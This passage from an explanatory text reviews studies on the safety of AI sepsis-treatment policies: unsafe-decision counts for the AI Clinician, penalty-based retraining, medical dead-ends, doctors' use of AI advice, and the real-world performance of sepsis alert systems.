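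Such habits can be common. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards and counted how often doctors' decisions met the definitions. The team included three people who had helped create the AI Clinician.

| Situation | Unsafe decision | Times it arose | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
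| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.9% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

In 984,269 recorded situations, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. Like the written rule in PROCO, the penalty adds knowledge about safety that the original reward lacks.

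The improvement is modest, and the retrained policy still recommended most of the unsafe decisions it had before. Some of the doctors' decisions may also have been reasonable, since those who left very low blood pressure untreated tended to do so when patients were otherwise fairly well. The test also covers only situations that arose under the doctors' care. A policy that gave different treatments would bring patients into other states, and the test does not count its unsafe decisions there.

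Even so, the count is more reliable than the study's estimated values, which were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, almost no patients would die under the original policy and about half would die under the doctors. But the 90-day mortality in the AI Clinician's development data was 18.9%.

Penalising single decisions does not identify patients whom no later treatment can save. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) call the state of such patients a medical dead-end, an infeasible state in which the violation is death. Their rule, treatment security, requires a policy to avoid a treatment in proportion to its chance of leading to a dead-end. If a dose has an 80% chance of doing so, the policy should avoid it at least 80% of the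 time. In the records of septic patients, the researchers found evidence of dead-ends and differences between the secure treatments and those the patients received.

Preparing a log can remove the deaths that reveal dead-ends. The AI Clinician's data excluded patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors, because the doctors were probably no longer trying to prolong life. Excluding them makes sense for learning which treatments help people survive, but many of these patients had probably reached a dead-end.

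### Evidence beyond the log

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) compared an off-policy estimate with the judgement of experts. The study used a model that recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar past patients. It evaluated the model with the same weighted importance sampling, although the model is not a reinforcement learning policy. On 6,928 patients, the model's estimated value was significantly higher than the doctors'. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

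Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 doctors written descriptions of complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment.

| Who decides | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Doctors who saw the recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| The model alone, if doctors had always followed it | 31.8% |

A policy that looks better than doctors on average can therefore be worse than them in the cases where they most need help. The doctors who saw the model's recommendation did much better than the model, often by choosing a treatment close to a poor suggestion instead of the suggestion itself. Their advantage over unaided doctors was not statistically significant.

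These sepsis studies tested their policies on old records, in simulation or on written cases, so they could not trace an injury to a flaw in a deployed policy's log. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was far from ready for use on patients. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most evidence on AI for fluid treatment was still retrospective.

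Hospitals do use systems that warn of sepsis without choosing a treatment, and *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes two with very different results. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. The doctors decided which alerts to act on, so the comparison was not randomised. The Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when an independent test found that it caught only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.
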